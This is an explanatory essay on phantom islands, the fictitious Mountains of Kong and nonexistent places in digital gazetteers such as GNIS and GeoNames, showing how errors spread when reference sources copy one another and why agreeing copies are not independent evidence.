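# Phantom islands and how errors spread when reference sources copy one another

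## How did places that do not exist get onto maps, and why did they stay?

A phantom island is one that appeared on maps but was later found never to have existed. Sailors and mapmakers produced well over a hundred of them, and a few stayed on maps for centuries. Mayda, a crescent-shaped island in the open Atlantic south-west of Ireland, appeared on a sea chart of 1367 and was still on a relief map that a Chicago publisher copyrighted in 1906. Mapmakers have also drawn mountain ranges, lakes and towns that never existed.

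Most of the people who drew Mayda were copying earlier maps. This was acceptable practice, since a mapmaker could not sail out and look for himself. His readers couldn't either, so a careful reader who doubted the island would have consulted a second map and found it there too. Phantom islands are therefore useful for studying what happens to a false statement when the works people check it against have copied one another.

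A reference source is a work that people consult for facts instead of checking the world themselves, such as a map, a gazetteer (a list of place names with their positions), a dictionary, an encyclopedia or a database. An upstream source is one that others copied. Dependent sources are sources that took the same item from a common origin, either directly or through other sources. If ten atlases all took an island from one chart, they provide only one piece of evidence that the island exists, not ten. Copying can damage the record by adding false information or by pushing out true information.

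The same question now arises with AI, because the text that AI systems learn from and the documents they look up can both fill up with copies of copies, as a shelf of atlases could. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, which it can then write. The text it learns from is its training corpus, and the text it writes is synthetic text. Many AI systems also use retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question is asked so that the model can answer from them. The documents often come from a knowledge base, a stored collection of facts or documents that people or AI systems consult.

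### How a false island began

Rupert Gould, a British naval officer who wrote about the puzzles of navigation, thought that until about 1600 an island on a chart had little better than an even chance of being real. In an essay that Jot101 reposted as *The Auroras and Other Doubtful Islands* (2014), he blamed the draughtsman's imagination and the misreading of older material. Sailors also added many false islands through honest mistakes.

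A captain could see a real island and write down the wrong position. In 1683 Ambrose Cowley reported an unknown island in the South Atlantic, later called Pepys Island. He had most likely seen the Falklands and placed them four degrees of latitude, about 440 kilometres, too far north. Charts then showed both the Falklands and Pepys Island. Errors in longitude were worse. Before good sea-going clocks, navigators found longitude by dead reckoning, which meant working out their position from the last known one using their speed, heading and the time since then. Each day's mistakes therefore carried over into the next day's figure.

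Chartmakers knew that one island could reach them under several names. In a memorandum in Charles Wilkes's 1845 narrative of the United States Exploring Expedition, which 19th Century Science reproduces, a chartmaker considers three Pacific islands called Clermont de Tonnerre, Minerva and Serle. One captain believed that Minerva was another name for Clermont de Tonnerre, while a second believed it was Serle. The chartmaker agreed with the second captain, and admitted that he had put several islands on his chart although their position was "rather doubtful".

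Other sailors mistook floating objects for land. In December 1821 the crew of the sealing ship *Emerald* reported a small, mountainous island south of New Zealand. Wilkes's expedition found no trace of it in 1840, and the most likely explanation is fog and icebergs. In warmer water, a raft of pumice, the floating stone that undersea volcanoes produce, can also look like an island. Pumice is the leading explanation for Sandy Island in the Coral Sea, which stayed on maps into the digital age.

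Mapmakers sometimes garbled names when they copied them. A map of 1569 shows an island west of Greenland called Groclant, which may be just a misreading of "Greenland". A map in a 1513 edition of Ptolemy's *Geography* labels Mayda "Asmaidas". It also labels Madeira "Amadera" and Gomera "Agomera", because the mapmaker joined the definite article to each name. A later copyist who knew only one form of a name could easily have taken the other for a different place.

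Some islands were invented. In *A Narrative of Four Voyages* (1832), the American sea captain Benjamin Morrell says he landed on an island far to the north-west of Hawaii, at 28°32′N, 177°4′E, on 12 July 1825. He describes it as about four miles round and moderately high, with some bushes, and calls it Byers's Island, after the owner of his ship. The date, size and bushes read like the notes of a man who had been there, but they were easy to make up. A magazine editor, Samuel Woodworth, may have ghostwritten the book, so it is unclear which of them invented the island. Atlas publishers included it anyway. The German *Stielers Handatlas* showed it with a question mark in 1891, an American naval manual listed it as doubtful in 1899, and some globes still showed it in the 1960s.

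A false island on a map could also lead sailors to misidentify real land. In 1558 the Venetian Nicolò Zeno published a map of the North Atlantic that he attributed to his ancestors' voyages. It showed a large island called Frisland, possibly Iceland under another name. Twenty years later the English captain Martin Frobisher sailed to the Arctic, and his men, expecting Frisland, mistook the coast of Greenland for it. They then mistook Baffin Island, further west, for Greenland.

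On the way home in September 1578, the crew of the *Emanuel* of Bridgwater, one of Martin Frobisher's ships, recorded a new island at about 57°N, between Ireland and Frisland. According to the usual reconstruction, they were near Greenland, at about 62°N, where light and ice deceived them, and their dead reckoning was off by several hundred kilometres. They might have recognised where they were with an accurate chart, but theirs showed Greenland somewhere else, so they took the land to be new.

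The *Emanuel* was a type of vessel called a buss, so the discovery was named Buss Island. In 1671 Thomas Shepard claimed to have explored and mapped it. As traffic in the Atlantic grew and crews kept failing to see the island, mapmakers made it smaller. By 1745 they had given up on an island above water and renamed it the Sunken Land of Buss. If the island had sunk, they could accept that nobody could find it and still not conclude that anyone had been wrong about it. John Ross sounded the spot in 1818 and found no bottom at 180 fathoms, about 330 metres.

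### Dougherty Island and its witnesses

Dougherty Island had better evidence than any of these. In 1841 Captain Daniel Dougherty of the whaler *James Stewart* reported land in the far south of the Pacific, about halfway between New Zealand and Cape Horn, at 59°20′S, 120°20′W. Captain Keates of the *Louise* reported it in 1860 at 59°20′S, 120°18′W, and Captain Stannard of the *Cingalese* in 1886 at 59°21′S, 119°7′W.

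The descriptions were also specific. According to a 1931 account held by the National Library of New Zealand, Dougherty passed within three cables of the island, a little over 500 metres. He judged it five or six miles long, and described a tall bluff in the north-east from which the land fell away to low ground in the south-west. Keates saw it from further away and thought it was round. Stannard stayed close to it for three days. The account also includes an earlier sighting, by a Captain Swain in 1800.

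The agreement among so many captains who reported land at almost the same spot in an empty ocean may be weaker evidence for an island than it seems, because their reports may not have been independent. Dougherty and Keates placed an island five or six miles long within two minutes of longitude of each other, about one nautical mile at that latitude, and Keates took his position from a distance. An error of four seconds in a ship's clock shifts the longitude by one minute, so two ships, nineteen years apart and weeks out of port, would have needed excellent clocks or good luck to match this closely by measurement alone. Keates may instead have had Dougherty's figures and written down the charted position of the island he thought he was looking at. None of these accounts shows which happened.

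Stannard's case is clearer. In February 1891 the *New Zealand Herald* printed a telegram about his report. According to the telegram, he had come across an island "marked on the chart as Dougherty's Island", which most mariners believed did not exist. The longitude in the telegram is 120°18′W, the same as Keates's to the minute, whereas later lists credit Stannard with a longitude about 37 nautical miles further east. Somebody between the ship and the newspaper may well have filled in the position from the chart. The telegram also places him on a different ship, the *Thurso*, so he may have been describing a sighting he made before taking command of that ship.

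In a letter to a newspaper about the same affair, now in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, a correspondent said he had looked the island up in Findlay's *Directory*, a standard handbook for navigating the Pacific, before he first wrote to the paper. He found little about it, doubts about its position, and no information less than 31 years old, which takes the record back to 1860 and Keates.

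Stannard could have honestly mistaken an iceberg for the island. Icebergs are common at 59° south, and one with a dirty flank and a bank of fog around it can look much like a snow-covered island. A captain who met a large white mass two hundred miles from the charted position, where the chart was empty, would call it an iceberg and sail on, and no one would hear of it. Near 59°20′S, 120°20′W, he could take the same mass for Dougherty Island. Many crews could have passed this kind of ice, but only those near the charted position would have reported the island. The later reports did contain new observations, but the captains took their interpretation, and probably some of their coordinates, from the chart.

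Removing Dougherty Island from maps took decades. In 1909 Captain J. K. Davis took Ernest Shackleton's ship *Nimrod* across the Southern Ocean with orders to look for four charted islands or groups marked "doubtful", including Emerald and Dougherty. *Voyage of the S.Y. "Nimrod"* (1910), by Davis, describes the plan, which was to land on any island he found and otherwise search the area and measure the depth. He found none of them. "I am inclined to think Dougherty Island has melted", he wrote elsewhere. In his own account, hosted by Project Gutenberg Australia, Shackleton wrote more cautiously that the search had "strengthened" the prevailing idea that the islands did not exist. In December 1930 the Norwegian survey ship *Norvegia* reached Dougherty Island's reported position and found water more than 2,000 fathoms (over 3,600 metres) deep, according to the *New Zealand Herald* (1931). An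 American atlas still showed the island in 1934.

### The Mountains of Kong

Historians have traced the copying most closely in the case of a mountain range that ran across nineteenth-century maps of West Africa. It began with a real sighting by the Scottish explorer Mungo Park, who travelled between 1795 and 1797 to the Niger, a river whose lower course Europeans did not know. South of Bamako, in what is now Mali, he saw very distant mountains, and people told him that they stood in a powerful kingdom called Kong. The geographers Bassett and Porter (1991) suggest in their history of the range, *'From the Best Authorities'*, that he was looking at isolated hills a little over 200 metres high.

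James Rennell, one of the most respected geographers in Britain, drew the maps for Park's book. He thought the Niger flowed east and ended in the interior without reaching the sea, and a long range of mountains to the south would explain why. In his appendix, which RareMaps quotes, he wrote that Park's discoveries proved, "by the courses of the great rivers" and from other reports, that a mountain chain ran from west to east between 10 and 11 degrees north. He said it spanned at least eight degrees of longitude, or nearly 900 kilometres. His reasoning was circular, because he inferred the mountains from the courses of rivers and then used the mountains to work out the Niger's course.

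*Improvements in Geography* (Library of Congress, 2023) notes that Rennell credited many individual place names on the 1798 map to their sources, which ranged from Park back to Ptolemy in the second century. Another of his authorities was Abu'l-Fida, a fourteenth-century Syrian prince whose ideas about African geography were "extremely vague", according to a historian quoted by Bassett and Porter. That historian could explain Rennell's reliance on the prince only by Rennell's anxiety to support his own theory. Bassett and Porter also identify a likely model for the range, a 1750s map by the French geographer Philippe Buache, who believed that mountain chains circled the whole earth and had drawn one across West Africa.

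The range also replaced a correct admission of ignorance. The French cartographer d'Anville routinely left unknown country blank, and on a map of 1729 he wrote, north of the Asante kingdom, "We have no knowledge whatsoever of what is beyond these lands". Rennell's mountains ran through the same country, and mapmakers who copied them filled in the blank and left out the admission.

Aaron Arrowsmith, a leading London mapmaker, included the Mountains of Kong in 1802, and others followed. They used their maps' titles to promote the copying. John Cary's 1811 map came "from the latest authorities", and an 1813 map was "drawn from the best authorities". Bassett and Porter assembled a sample of forty maps, published between 1798 and 1892, that both draw and name the range. Mental Floss, in *The Mountains of Kong*, puts the total at several hundred.

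The forty maps disagree about the length and position of the mountains. The range is 525 kilometres long on a German map of 1850 and 3,950 on an American one of 1848. The average is 1,874 kilometres, about twice the minimum that Rennell had argued for. The average latitude shifted from about 10° north before 1850 to 9° after it, a distance of over a hundred kilometres. Writers also added details. Mental Floss lists descriptions of the peaks as granite or limestone, bare or snow-covered, and 2,500 or 14,000 feet high. These differences arose because mapmakers and writers filled in what the original had left open, without anyone having looked for himself. Readers usually take differences in detail, combined with agreement on the main point, as a sign that each author made his own observations.

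René Caillié, Hugh Clapperton and the brothers Richard and John Lander all travelled to the region, but they helped keep the range on the maps instead of correcting them. They found real hills, and, according to Princeton University Library's *Evolution of the Map of Central, East & West Africa*, later explorers believed they were confirming what others had already seen. Stannard had been in the same situation, but the range was much larger, and scattered high ground could be mistaken for part of it.

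Some people doubted the Kong Mountains quite early. In 1815 the editors of Park's last journal discussed a proposal that the Niger flowed south and was really the Congo. One of their objections was the Kong Mountains, "of which there appears to be no doubt". Rennell had inferred the range partly from a theory about the river, and the editors now treated it as a fact by which to judge other theories. An anonymous critic in the *Quarterly Review* challenged them on the point the same year. James MacQueen, who argued correctly that the Niger reached the Atlantic, left a gap in the mountains on his map to let the river through.

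In 1830, the Landers followed the Niger down to the Gulf of Guinea, which disproved Rennell's theory that mountains kept the river from reaching that coast. The mountains should have been reconsidered then, but they stayed on maps for another sixty years. By 1830, a mapmaker who wanted to justify them could cite thirty years of maps without going back to Rennell's argument, or even knowing there had been one.

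The French officer Louis-Gustave Binger disproved the existence of the Mountains of Kong. In a letter of December 1886 asking his government for money, quoted in *Drawing the Line* (Bassett, 2025), he gave the mountains as one of his reasons for going, since they had a reputation for gold and France knew so little about them. He learned on the road to Kong that they did not exist, and he reached the town on 20 February 1888. *Kong et sa région* (Bernus, 1960) describes the country around it as a monotonous plain at 250 to 300 metres with a few granite domes. A line of hills to the east is 500 to 600 metres high, but it runs from south to north. In July 1888 an article in the Paris newspaper *Le Temps*, reprinted in *Gustave Binger* (Entreprises coloniales, 2024), still reported that he had arrived at the mountain massif of Kong and meant to explore it carefully.

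Binger announced his findings to the Paris Geographical Society in December 1889, and mapmakers dropped the range fairly quickly, again without checking for themselves. In Bassett and Porter's account, Binger became the new authority on the region, and mapmakers copied him as they had once copied Rennell. Copying corrected the maps this time because Binger had been to the region himself.

Bassett shows that Binger's own map also relied mostly on hearsay, with most of its routes and place names coming from African traders, pilgrims and guides. But it used a convention by then usual on French maps of Africa, with solid lines for routes that a European had travelled and measured and dashed lines for routes that local people had described. The convention reflected a low opinion of African knowledge, but it let readers see what each line was based on. The copies of Rennell's range made no such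 distinction, so mountains that one man had seen from a great distance and another had extended by argument were drawn the same way as well-documented ranges like the Alps.

The Mountains of Kong kept appearing in print in the twentieth century. Big Think's *The Fabulous (and Indeed False) Mountains of Kong* identifies them in a Viennese school atlas of 1905 and in a report on the solar eclipse of 1908. The *Oxford Advanced Atlas* of 1928 left them off its map but still listed them in its index, at 8°40′N, 5°0′W. They appeared again in *Goode's World Atlas* in 1995.

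### Bermeja and the difficulty of proving an absence

Most arguments over phantom places ended when people stopped caring about them. Bermeja, a small island off the north coast of Yucatán, was an exception. Alonso de Santa Cruz listed it in 1539, and soon afterwards Alonso de Chaves gave it a precise position and explained that it was called *bermeja*, or "reddish", because it looked that colour from a distance. It stayed on maps into the twentieth century. From 1844 some British maps showed it under about 60 fathoms of water, just as mapmakers had earlier tried to keep Buss on the map by saying it had sunk.

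A survey in 1997 failed to find Bermeja. The island became important in 2008 because Mexico and the United States were negotiating over oil rights in the Gulf of Mexico, and land at that spot would have extended Mexico's maritime zone. Six Mexican senators suggested that the Americans might have secretly destroyed it. The lower house of the Mexican congress asked the National Autonomous University of Mexico to make a thorough search, and in 2009 its researchers reported finding no island and no sign that one had sunk.

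The searchers were right to limit their finding to the coordinates they had, but such a finding can't prove that an island never existed. One landing is enough to show that an island exists, while a search that finds nothing leaves several explanations open. The island could lie somewhat to the east, or it could have eroded, sunk or blown up, as a few real islands have.

A ship like the *Nimrod* would have needed about sixteen days to search thoroughly for a single island at 59° south in June, even without fog. This rough estimate assumes that the island could lie anywhere within 60 nautical miles of its charted position, a circle of about 11,300 square nautical miles. If the lookout can spot land 10 miles away on either side, the ship sweeps a strip 20 miles wide and must sail about 565 miles to cover the circle. At six knots, with about six hours of daylight, it can search along 36 miles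 of track a day.

### Why copying made sense

Given such costs, no chartmaker could verify more than a small part of what he printed, so the only way to chart an ocean was to copy. Nearly everything that mapmakers copied was true. A publisher who included only the coasts he had surveyed himself would have sold a much worse map.

For sea charts there was a further reason to keep a doubtful island, which was that the two possible mistakes had very different prices. If a chartmaker left out a real rock, a ship could strike it at night and lose everyone aboard. If he left in a false one, captains steered around empty water and lost a few hours. Call the probability that the island exists *p*, the expected loss from omitting a real island *L*, and the expected cost of showing a false one *d*. Keeping it on the chart is the better choice whenever

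*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *d*, which is the same as *p* > *d* / (*d* + *L*).

If *L* is a thousand times *d*, the chartmaker should keep the island as long as he thinks the chance that it exists is above about one in a thousand. A failed search might reasonably lower his estimate from one in two to one in fifty, and he should still print the island. By this reasoning, chartmakers were often right to keep phantom islands on their charts.

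Someone who sees an island on a chart naturally assumes that the chartmaker believed it existed, but he may have included it only because he could not rule it out. Some charts carried a warning such as "existence doubtful", but copyists could easily leave it out, and the island then looked like any other.

The argument from shipwreck does not apply to inland features such as the Mountains of Kong. Atlas publishers had weaker reasons for keeping the range. Their competitors showed it, and a blank space looked like ignorance. The error misled merchants and officials in Europe, who thought the range was a barrier between the coast and the interior, although Kong was a trading town that linked the two.

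A false island did little harm as long as only sailors used the chart. Isle Phelipeaux, in Lake Superior, was probably a duplicate of the real Isle Royale. It was harmless to people in canoes, but in 1783 the negotiators of the Treaty of Paris used it as a landmark for the border between the United States and British territory, and surveyors later had to establish that it did not exist.

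## How did map errors pass into digital databases?

In the late twentieth century, mapping agencies converted their paper charts into computer files. Engravers had to redraw features such as the Mountains of Kong to copy them, but anyone with these files could copy every coastline in the world without looking at any of them. If a file contained a false island, so did whatever people built from it. Sandy Island, charted in the Coral Sea between Australia and New Caledonia, lasted this way until 2012.

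### Sandy Island

The whaling ship *Velocity* reported the island in 1876, at about 19°S, 160°E, some 500 kilometres north-west of New Caledonia. *Obituary* (Seton et al., 2013) identifies a British Admiralty chart of 1908 as the first map to show it there. Later databases showed it as about 25 kilometres long and 5 wide. Other ships failed to find it, and charts began to mark it "ED", the international abbreviation for "existence doubtful".

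The government offices that make sea charts eventually removed Sandy Island. Seton and colleagues date the French removal to 1974 and the Australian one to 1985, and Australian soundings around and over the site show water 1,488 to 2,353 metres deep. GIM International's *Sandy Island Mystery Solved 33 Years Ago* instead reports that the French service sent naval patrol aircraft to look for the island and deleted it through a notice to mariners in March 1979. By either account, both services had removed it by 1985, and hydrographic offices in other countries received the news.

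Sandy Island survived in the World Vector Shoreline, a digital map of the world's coastlines that a US government agency made by tracing paper charts. It's unclear how the island got in. GEBCO's *"Disappearance" of Sandy Island* (2012), a notice from an international project that maps the sea floor, dates the tracing to before countries removed the island from their charts. But Seton and colleagues cite a description of the database from 1990, five years after Australia removed it. Neither source identifies the chart the agency used, which may have been an old one or one from a country that had ignored the removals.

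Because the database was free and easy to use with common mapping software, earth scientists adopted it as their standard coastline. A coastline file contains only outlines, so it left out the "ED" (existence doubtful) that sailors had seen printed next to this island, and users saw an island drawn like any other.

In October 2012 the Australian research ship *Southern Surveyor* was on a 25-day voyage to study the geology of the eastern Coral Sea. The scientists aboard noticed that their datasets and Google Earth showed Sandy Island, while the ship's navigation charts showed deep water. The ship passed 5 kilometres south of the supposed island. The crew saw open ocean, and the echo sounder recorded depths of at least about 1,300 metres along the track.

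### The land mask

When the story reached the press that November, some scientists wrote on online forums that the island must be real, and their evidence looked good. GEBCO's model of the sea floor and another model derived from satellite data both put Sandy Island one metre above sea level, and the American ETOPO model put it at two metres. Satellite maps of sea temperature had a gap in the same place, as they do over land. These products came from different teams using different instruments.

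Many satellite maps of sea temperature also took their coastlines from the World Vector Shoreline. A program that calculates sea temperature from satellite readings gives meaningless results over land, so its makers supply a land mask, a file that marks each cell of the map as land or water. Many made this mask from the World Vector Shoreline, which showed a phantom island in the Coral Sea. The satellite recorded water there, but the program found the cell marked as land and left it blank. A scientist who saw the blank on the finished map concluded that the satellite had found an island.

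No instrument had detected Sandy Island, and because the products all relied on one file, their agreement was hardly better evidence than that file alone. The mask was also worse than an ordinary copied error, such as a phantom island in an atlas, because it both added false land to the temperature maps and removed the true measurements that would have exposed the mistake.

According to GEBCO's reconstruction, its model took land data, including the one-metre height, from SRTM30, a global land-elevation model that had apparently relied on the World Vector Shoreline. Nobody had measured that height, which was probably a filler for cells that had to be land but had no recorded height. GEBCO published a companion grid that marked which cells came from soundings or existing datasets and which from interpolation. But this kind of record goes back only one step, so a user could learn that a cell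 came from another dataset without learning where that dataset got it.

Google Earth displayed satellite photographs inside coastlines and sea-floor data outside them. It had a coastline for Sandy Island but no photograph of land there, so it displayed a black shape 25 kilometres long.

Some of the independent evidence could also have misled people. Satellites that measure gravity had found a strong anomaly just west of the supposed island, which suggests a mountain on the sea floor. The mountain is real, and charts already gave its depth as 1,474 metres, but gravity measurements alone can't show how close a mountain comes to the surface. Ordinary satellite images gave clearer evidence, showing no land and no change in water colour that would indicate a shallow reef. Anyone could have checked these images before 2012, but people rarely check whether a 25-kilometre island exists when every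 dataset includes it.

Once people looked, they corrected the error quickly. Within a week, scientists comparing old maps and datasets had traced it to the shoreline file. By April 2013, the maintainers of the main coastline database derived from that file and of the satellite-derived sea-floor model had deleted the island, and Google had removed both the black shape and the name. GEBCO issued an erratum and left the correction to a future edition.

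The French and Australian hydrographic services had known for decades that Sandy Island did not exist. *GIM International* points this out and concludes that people should use official charts. That is good advice for sailors, but a scientist who needs a land mask for temperature readings has no reason to follow notices to mariners, and the hydrographic services had no list of everyone who had downloaded a coastline. Those users finally learned of the error through the news, because the "undiscovery" was the most-read story of 2012 on the *Sydney Morning Herald*'s website. An obscure error in the same file would not have received that coverage.

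### Towns made from railway sidings

Databases have also put many nonexistent places in well-surveyed country, which is easier to inspect than the open ocean. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs the Geographic Names Information System (GNIS), the US government's official database of place names. Each entry has a name, a position and a feature class, such as "stream" or "summit". The class "populated place" means a named community with a permanent human population, from a few rural buildings to a large city.

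Most of the entries came from the Survey's own topographic maps, which staff read by eye. The maps distinguished villages from railway sidings and ranches by small differences in lettering, which the staff sometimes missed. Wikipedia's essay on the reliability of GNIS data, which volunteer editors wrote after years of cleaning up the results, lists "populated places" that turned out to be windmills, a stand of trees, a summer camp and a set of industrial rail spurs named after railway employees. Another entry, Monkey Box, Florida, was a box in the marshes of Lake Okeechobee.

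The USGS treats the names and positions in GNIS as official, but not these labels. USGS's *What is the Geographic Names Information System (GNIS)?* explains that feature classes exist only to help people retrieve similar entries. Wikipedia editors generally presume that a populated, legally recognised place deserves an article, so whether a place had an article could depend on a label meant for searching. Editors created thousands of short articles in bulk from the database.

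Wikipedia's articles also often replaced GNIS's term "populated place" with "unincorporated community", which sounds more definite and which nobody had found in any other source. Google Maps, which already took place names from GNIS, then copied the phrase from Wikipedia to describe these places. A reader who doubted a Wikipedia article could check Google Maps and find the same words.

Jolly Dump, South Dakota, was a spot where railway workers loaded and unloaded cars. *Jolly Dump, South Dakota*, a page on the map website TopoQuest, lists it as a populated place at 44.59360° north, 103.86798° west, 3,221 feet above sea level. The open gazetteer Who's On First took its record from GeoNames, a large worldwide database of place names. That record has the same position to the fifth decimal place and an elevation of 982 metres, which is 3,221 feet rounded to the nearest metre. A fifth decimal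 of latitude is about one metre on the ground. A village has no exact point to measure, so two people who located one independently would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

The Who's On First record gives the population of Jolly Dump as zero. A zero in such a field may mean only that nobody entered a number, so it was not a clear warning. The same record links to Wikipedia's article on Jolly Dump, so the two appear to corroborate each other, although both derive from the same database entry.

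Other websites generated pages about these places automatically. The Wikipedia editors found a weather forecast for Jolly Dump, a list of nearby FedEx offices, a Facebook page of things to do there, and a travel company that promised "a fantastic range of hotels". People sometimes cited pages like these in deletion debates as proof that a place was real. The writers who described the Mountains of Kong as granite or limestone had to invent those details themselves. Here a program inserted a name into a template, so the travel company could advertise hotels in Jolly Dump without any of its staff having heard of the place.

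A small misreading started such a chain at Haberman, in the New York borough of Queens. Haberman was a railway station that opened in 1892 to serve the Haberman Manufacturing Company and closed in 1998. On the topographic map, only the spacing of the letters distinguished the station from a community. Whoever transcribed the map missed this, and Haberman became a neighbourhood on Google Maps, which removed the name in 2019. TopoZone's *Haberman Topo Map in Queens County NY* classes it as a "City" and gives its position to seven decimal places of a degree, or about a centimetre. Wikipedia escaped this error because its editors already had an article on the station, written from a different source.

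### Warnings that did not survive copying

Many phantoms in GNIS began as real hamlets that emptied out, rather than as misreadings. *Identifying Wisconsin's Cartographic Phantoms* (Wisconsin Geospatial News, 2023) describes how staff in the State Cartographer's Office collected more than 600 suspected phantoms in the state and looked for the clearest cases. Within a quarter of a mile of each official position, they counted the residential plots that held buildings or other improvements worth more than $800, a threshold that excluded plots with only a shed. Fifty-eight places had no such plots. Staff then used aerial images, gaps in the property records and some site visits to narrow the list to 31 likely phantoms.

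This test catches only places with no houses nearby, so it misses a phantom place if even one farmhouse stands near it. It also can't distinguish a village that vanished from one that never existed.

The Wisconsin office wanted the USGS to label the 31 names "historical" rather than delete them. In GNIS, that label means that a feature no longer exists or no longer serves its original purpose. Like "existence doubtful" on a chart, the label is easy to lose in copying. The Boston news site Universal Hub reported that MapQuest, an online map service, had ignored the label on Newstead Monteglade, a former neighbourhood whose site is now a park, and was showing it as a current part of the city. TopoZone's page on Haberman keeps the label for another Queens locality, Columbusville, but lists "Columbusville (historical)" among nearby cities.

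Even people who keep the "historical" label may not know what it means. The USGS says in one answer on its website that a ghost town may or may not count as historical, and in another that a ghost town is abandoned and therefore not historical.

Converting coordinates to decimals can unintentionally hide how imprecise they are. Older gazetteers often gave positions in degrees and minutes, so a reader who saw 14°05′ N knew it was precise to roughly a minute of latitude, or about 1.85 kilometres. GeoNames publishes positions as decimals, so the same figure becomes 14.08333, which looks accurate to a metre.

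Ahlers (2013), in *Assessment of the Accuracy of GeoNames Gazetteer Data*, measured how common this was. He had wanted to use GeoNames for a search engine in Honduras, and noticed that places in the capital lay in rows and columns on the map. When he converted the decimal coordinates back to degrees, minutes and seconds, 9,391 of the 12,237 populated places in Honduras fell on a whole minute in both latitude and longitude. If seconds were spread evenly, only about one in 3,600 would, or three or four places. (Ahlers gives the chance as one in 10,000, but that would require 100 seconds in a minute.)

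His figures for five of the nine countries he examined show how uneven the database was:

| Country | Populated places | Position in whole minutes | Same point as another place | Near-identical repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 12,237 | 77% | 39% | 1.9% |
| Guatemala | 6,497 | 86% | 21% | 0.7% |
| Nicaragua | 2,938 | 19% | under 1% | 0.5% |
| Norway | 9,863 | 56% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Germany | 91,308 | 21% | 1% | 0.2% |

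The last column counts places that have the same name and class as another place within two kilometres. The true rates may be higher, because the count omits duplicates with different spellings. However, a few of the pairs could be separate places. Ahlers also found points on the north coast of Honduras that had shifted about 5.5 kilometres, some into the sea.

Ahlers couldn't repair much of this. GeoNames had merged many sources without publishing how, and it kept no record of which source each entry came from. He could see on the map that a more precise source had covered two rectangular areas of Honduras, but he couldn't tell which source it was. Without knowing the sources, he couldn't separate the reliable entries from the others, let alone correct a bad source once and have the fix apply to everything taken from it, as the scientists had done with Sandy Island.

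### Lsjbot

Two years later, a program called Lsjbot began turning GeoNames data into Wikipedia articles. Sverker Johansson, a Swedish physicist, had written it to create articles by putting values from databases into sentences he wrote in advance. It had started mainly with plants and animals, and wrote up to 10,000 articles a day. By January 2019 it had produced about 9.5 million, mostly in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines that Johansson's wife speaks. GMA News' *Cebuano Wikipedia, the world's second-largest Wiki edition* reports that a Wikipedia administrator found bots had created 99.12% of the Cebuano edition's articles.

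Anders, a supporter of the project, wrote to a Wikipedia mailing list that the people behind the geographical articles had spent months studying GeoNames, which then had about nine million entries. They planned to skip regions where the data was poor, and had dropped the desert wells of Bahrain because they knew too little about them. He judged the data very good in most areas. He doesn't list the regions they skipped, so it is unclear whether the errors Ahlers measured in Central America reached Wikipedia.

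Even a low error rate produces many errors in a database this large. If near-identical repeats were as rare throughout GeoNames as among German towns, they would affect about 15,000 of its nine million entries. At the Honduran rate, they would affect about 170,000. Both figures are rough, because Ahlers counted only populated places and GeoNames also lists other features, such as rivers and hills. A person writing articles one at a time might notice that he had described the same village the day before, but a program would miss the repeat unless someone had written it to check for duplicates.

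Lsjbot also multiplied errors within an article. Anders explained that it searched for the nearest lake, mountain and major town and included them in the text. It had to find these from the coordinates, so if a village's coordinates were five kilometres off, the article could name the wrong lake and the wrong mountain, and each would read like a separate fact about the village.

Few people were available to catch such mistakes. In November 2026 the Cebuano Wikipedia had 6,116,266 articles and 245 active users, or about 25,000 articles per user. Checking that many at one minute each would take a user about ten weeks of full-time work, and confirming that a hill in another country exists takes longer than a minute. A proposal in 2018 to delete the whole edition and start again won little support.

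The Swedish editors, who were more numerous, changed their minds about the project. Lsjbot stopped writing there in November 2016, when the Swedish edition had nearly 3.8 million articles, and by December 2021 deletions had brought it below 2.8 million. Since most of GeoNames is accurate, many of the deleted articles presumably described real places. When false entries are mixed with true ones and there are too many to check individually, editors can remove the errors only by also removing a lot of correct information.

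### Deletions that do not last

When an atlas publisher dropped the Mountains of Kong, they stayed out of that atlas unless someone drew them again. In a database that takes in regular updates, a deleted record can return without anyone re-entering it. Imports usually compare the source with the target and add whatever is missing. Unless someone keeps a list of deletions, the program will add back a place that an editor removed last week as a duplicate, just as it adds places that nobody has entered yet.

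Names can also return to maps after a long absence. Bakers Corners, in Dane County, Wisconsin, is a road junction among fields. In a 1947 book on the county's place names, the linguist Frederic Cassidy recorded that people had already stopped using the name. Wisconsin Geospatial News' *There's No There There! (Part 1)* finds it on none of the county atlases from the mid-1800s onward, and on none of the USGS topographic maps from 1955 to 1980. The name then appears on the USGS maps of 2010 and 2013, the first editions of an all-digital series that takes its names for such places from GNIS. Buss's Corners, another junction in the county, has much the same history. The USGS dropped both names from later editions, but Google Maps still had them when the article appeared.

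A database that stops copying from its source avoids this, but it also stops receiving corrections. Volunteers at OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit, imported large parts of GNIS between 2008 and 2011 and have made no substantial import since. The USGS has since withdrawn records, mostly because they duplicated others and sometimes because the feature had never existed. In June 2024, OpenStreetMap still contained 4,270 features from withdrawn records and another 7,271 that GNIS now labels as historical.

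## When do several agreeing sources count as only one?

Someone who doubts that a place exists may look it up in several databases, and will usually grow more confident each time the name turns up. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much more likely each new source was to list the place if it is real than if it is not, which can be quantified using probability theory.

### Three maps and three copies

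Suppose that sailors have reported 10,000 islands, of which 100 are real. Suppose a map shows a real island 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. The map will show 90 real islands and 990 false ones. If a reported island is on the map, the chance that it exists is 90 in 1,080, or about 8%. That is up from 1% without the map, but the island still probably doesn't exist.

A second, independent mapmaker will show 81 of those 90 real islands and only 99 of the 990 false ones, so an island on both maps has a 45% chance of being real. With a third independent map, about 73 real islands and 10 false ones will be on all three, which raises the chance to 88%. But if the second and third maps are copies of the first, they show all the same islands, and the chance stays at 8%.

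The general rule, called Bayes's rule, is easiest to use with odds. Write *E* for "the island exists" and *M* for "the map shows it". P(*M* | *E*) is the probability that the map shows the island if it exists, and P(*M* | not *E*) is the probability that the map shows it if it doesn't. Then

new odds = old odds × P(*M* | *E*) / P(*M* | not *E*).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which here is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the old odds are 1 to 99. Three independent maps each multiply the odds by 9, giving 729 to 99, which is the same 88%. For each later map, both probabilities must be calculated given what the earlier maps show. An exact copy of a map that shows the island is certain to show it too, whether or not the island exists, so its ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

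Two maps are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the island exists, the first gives no further clue about what the second will show. Good maps can be independent and still agree often, because they are mostly right.

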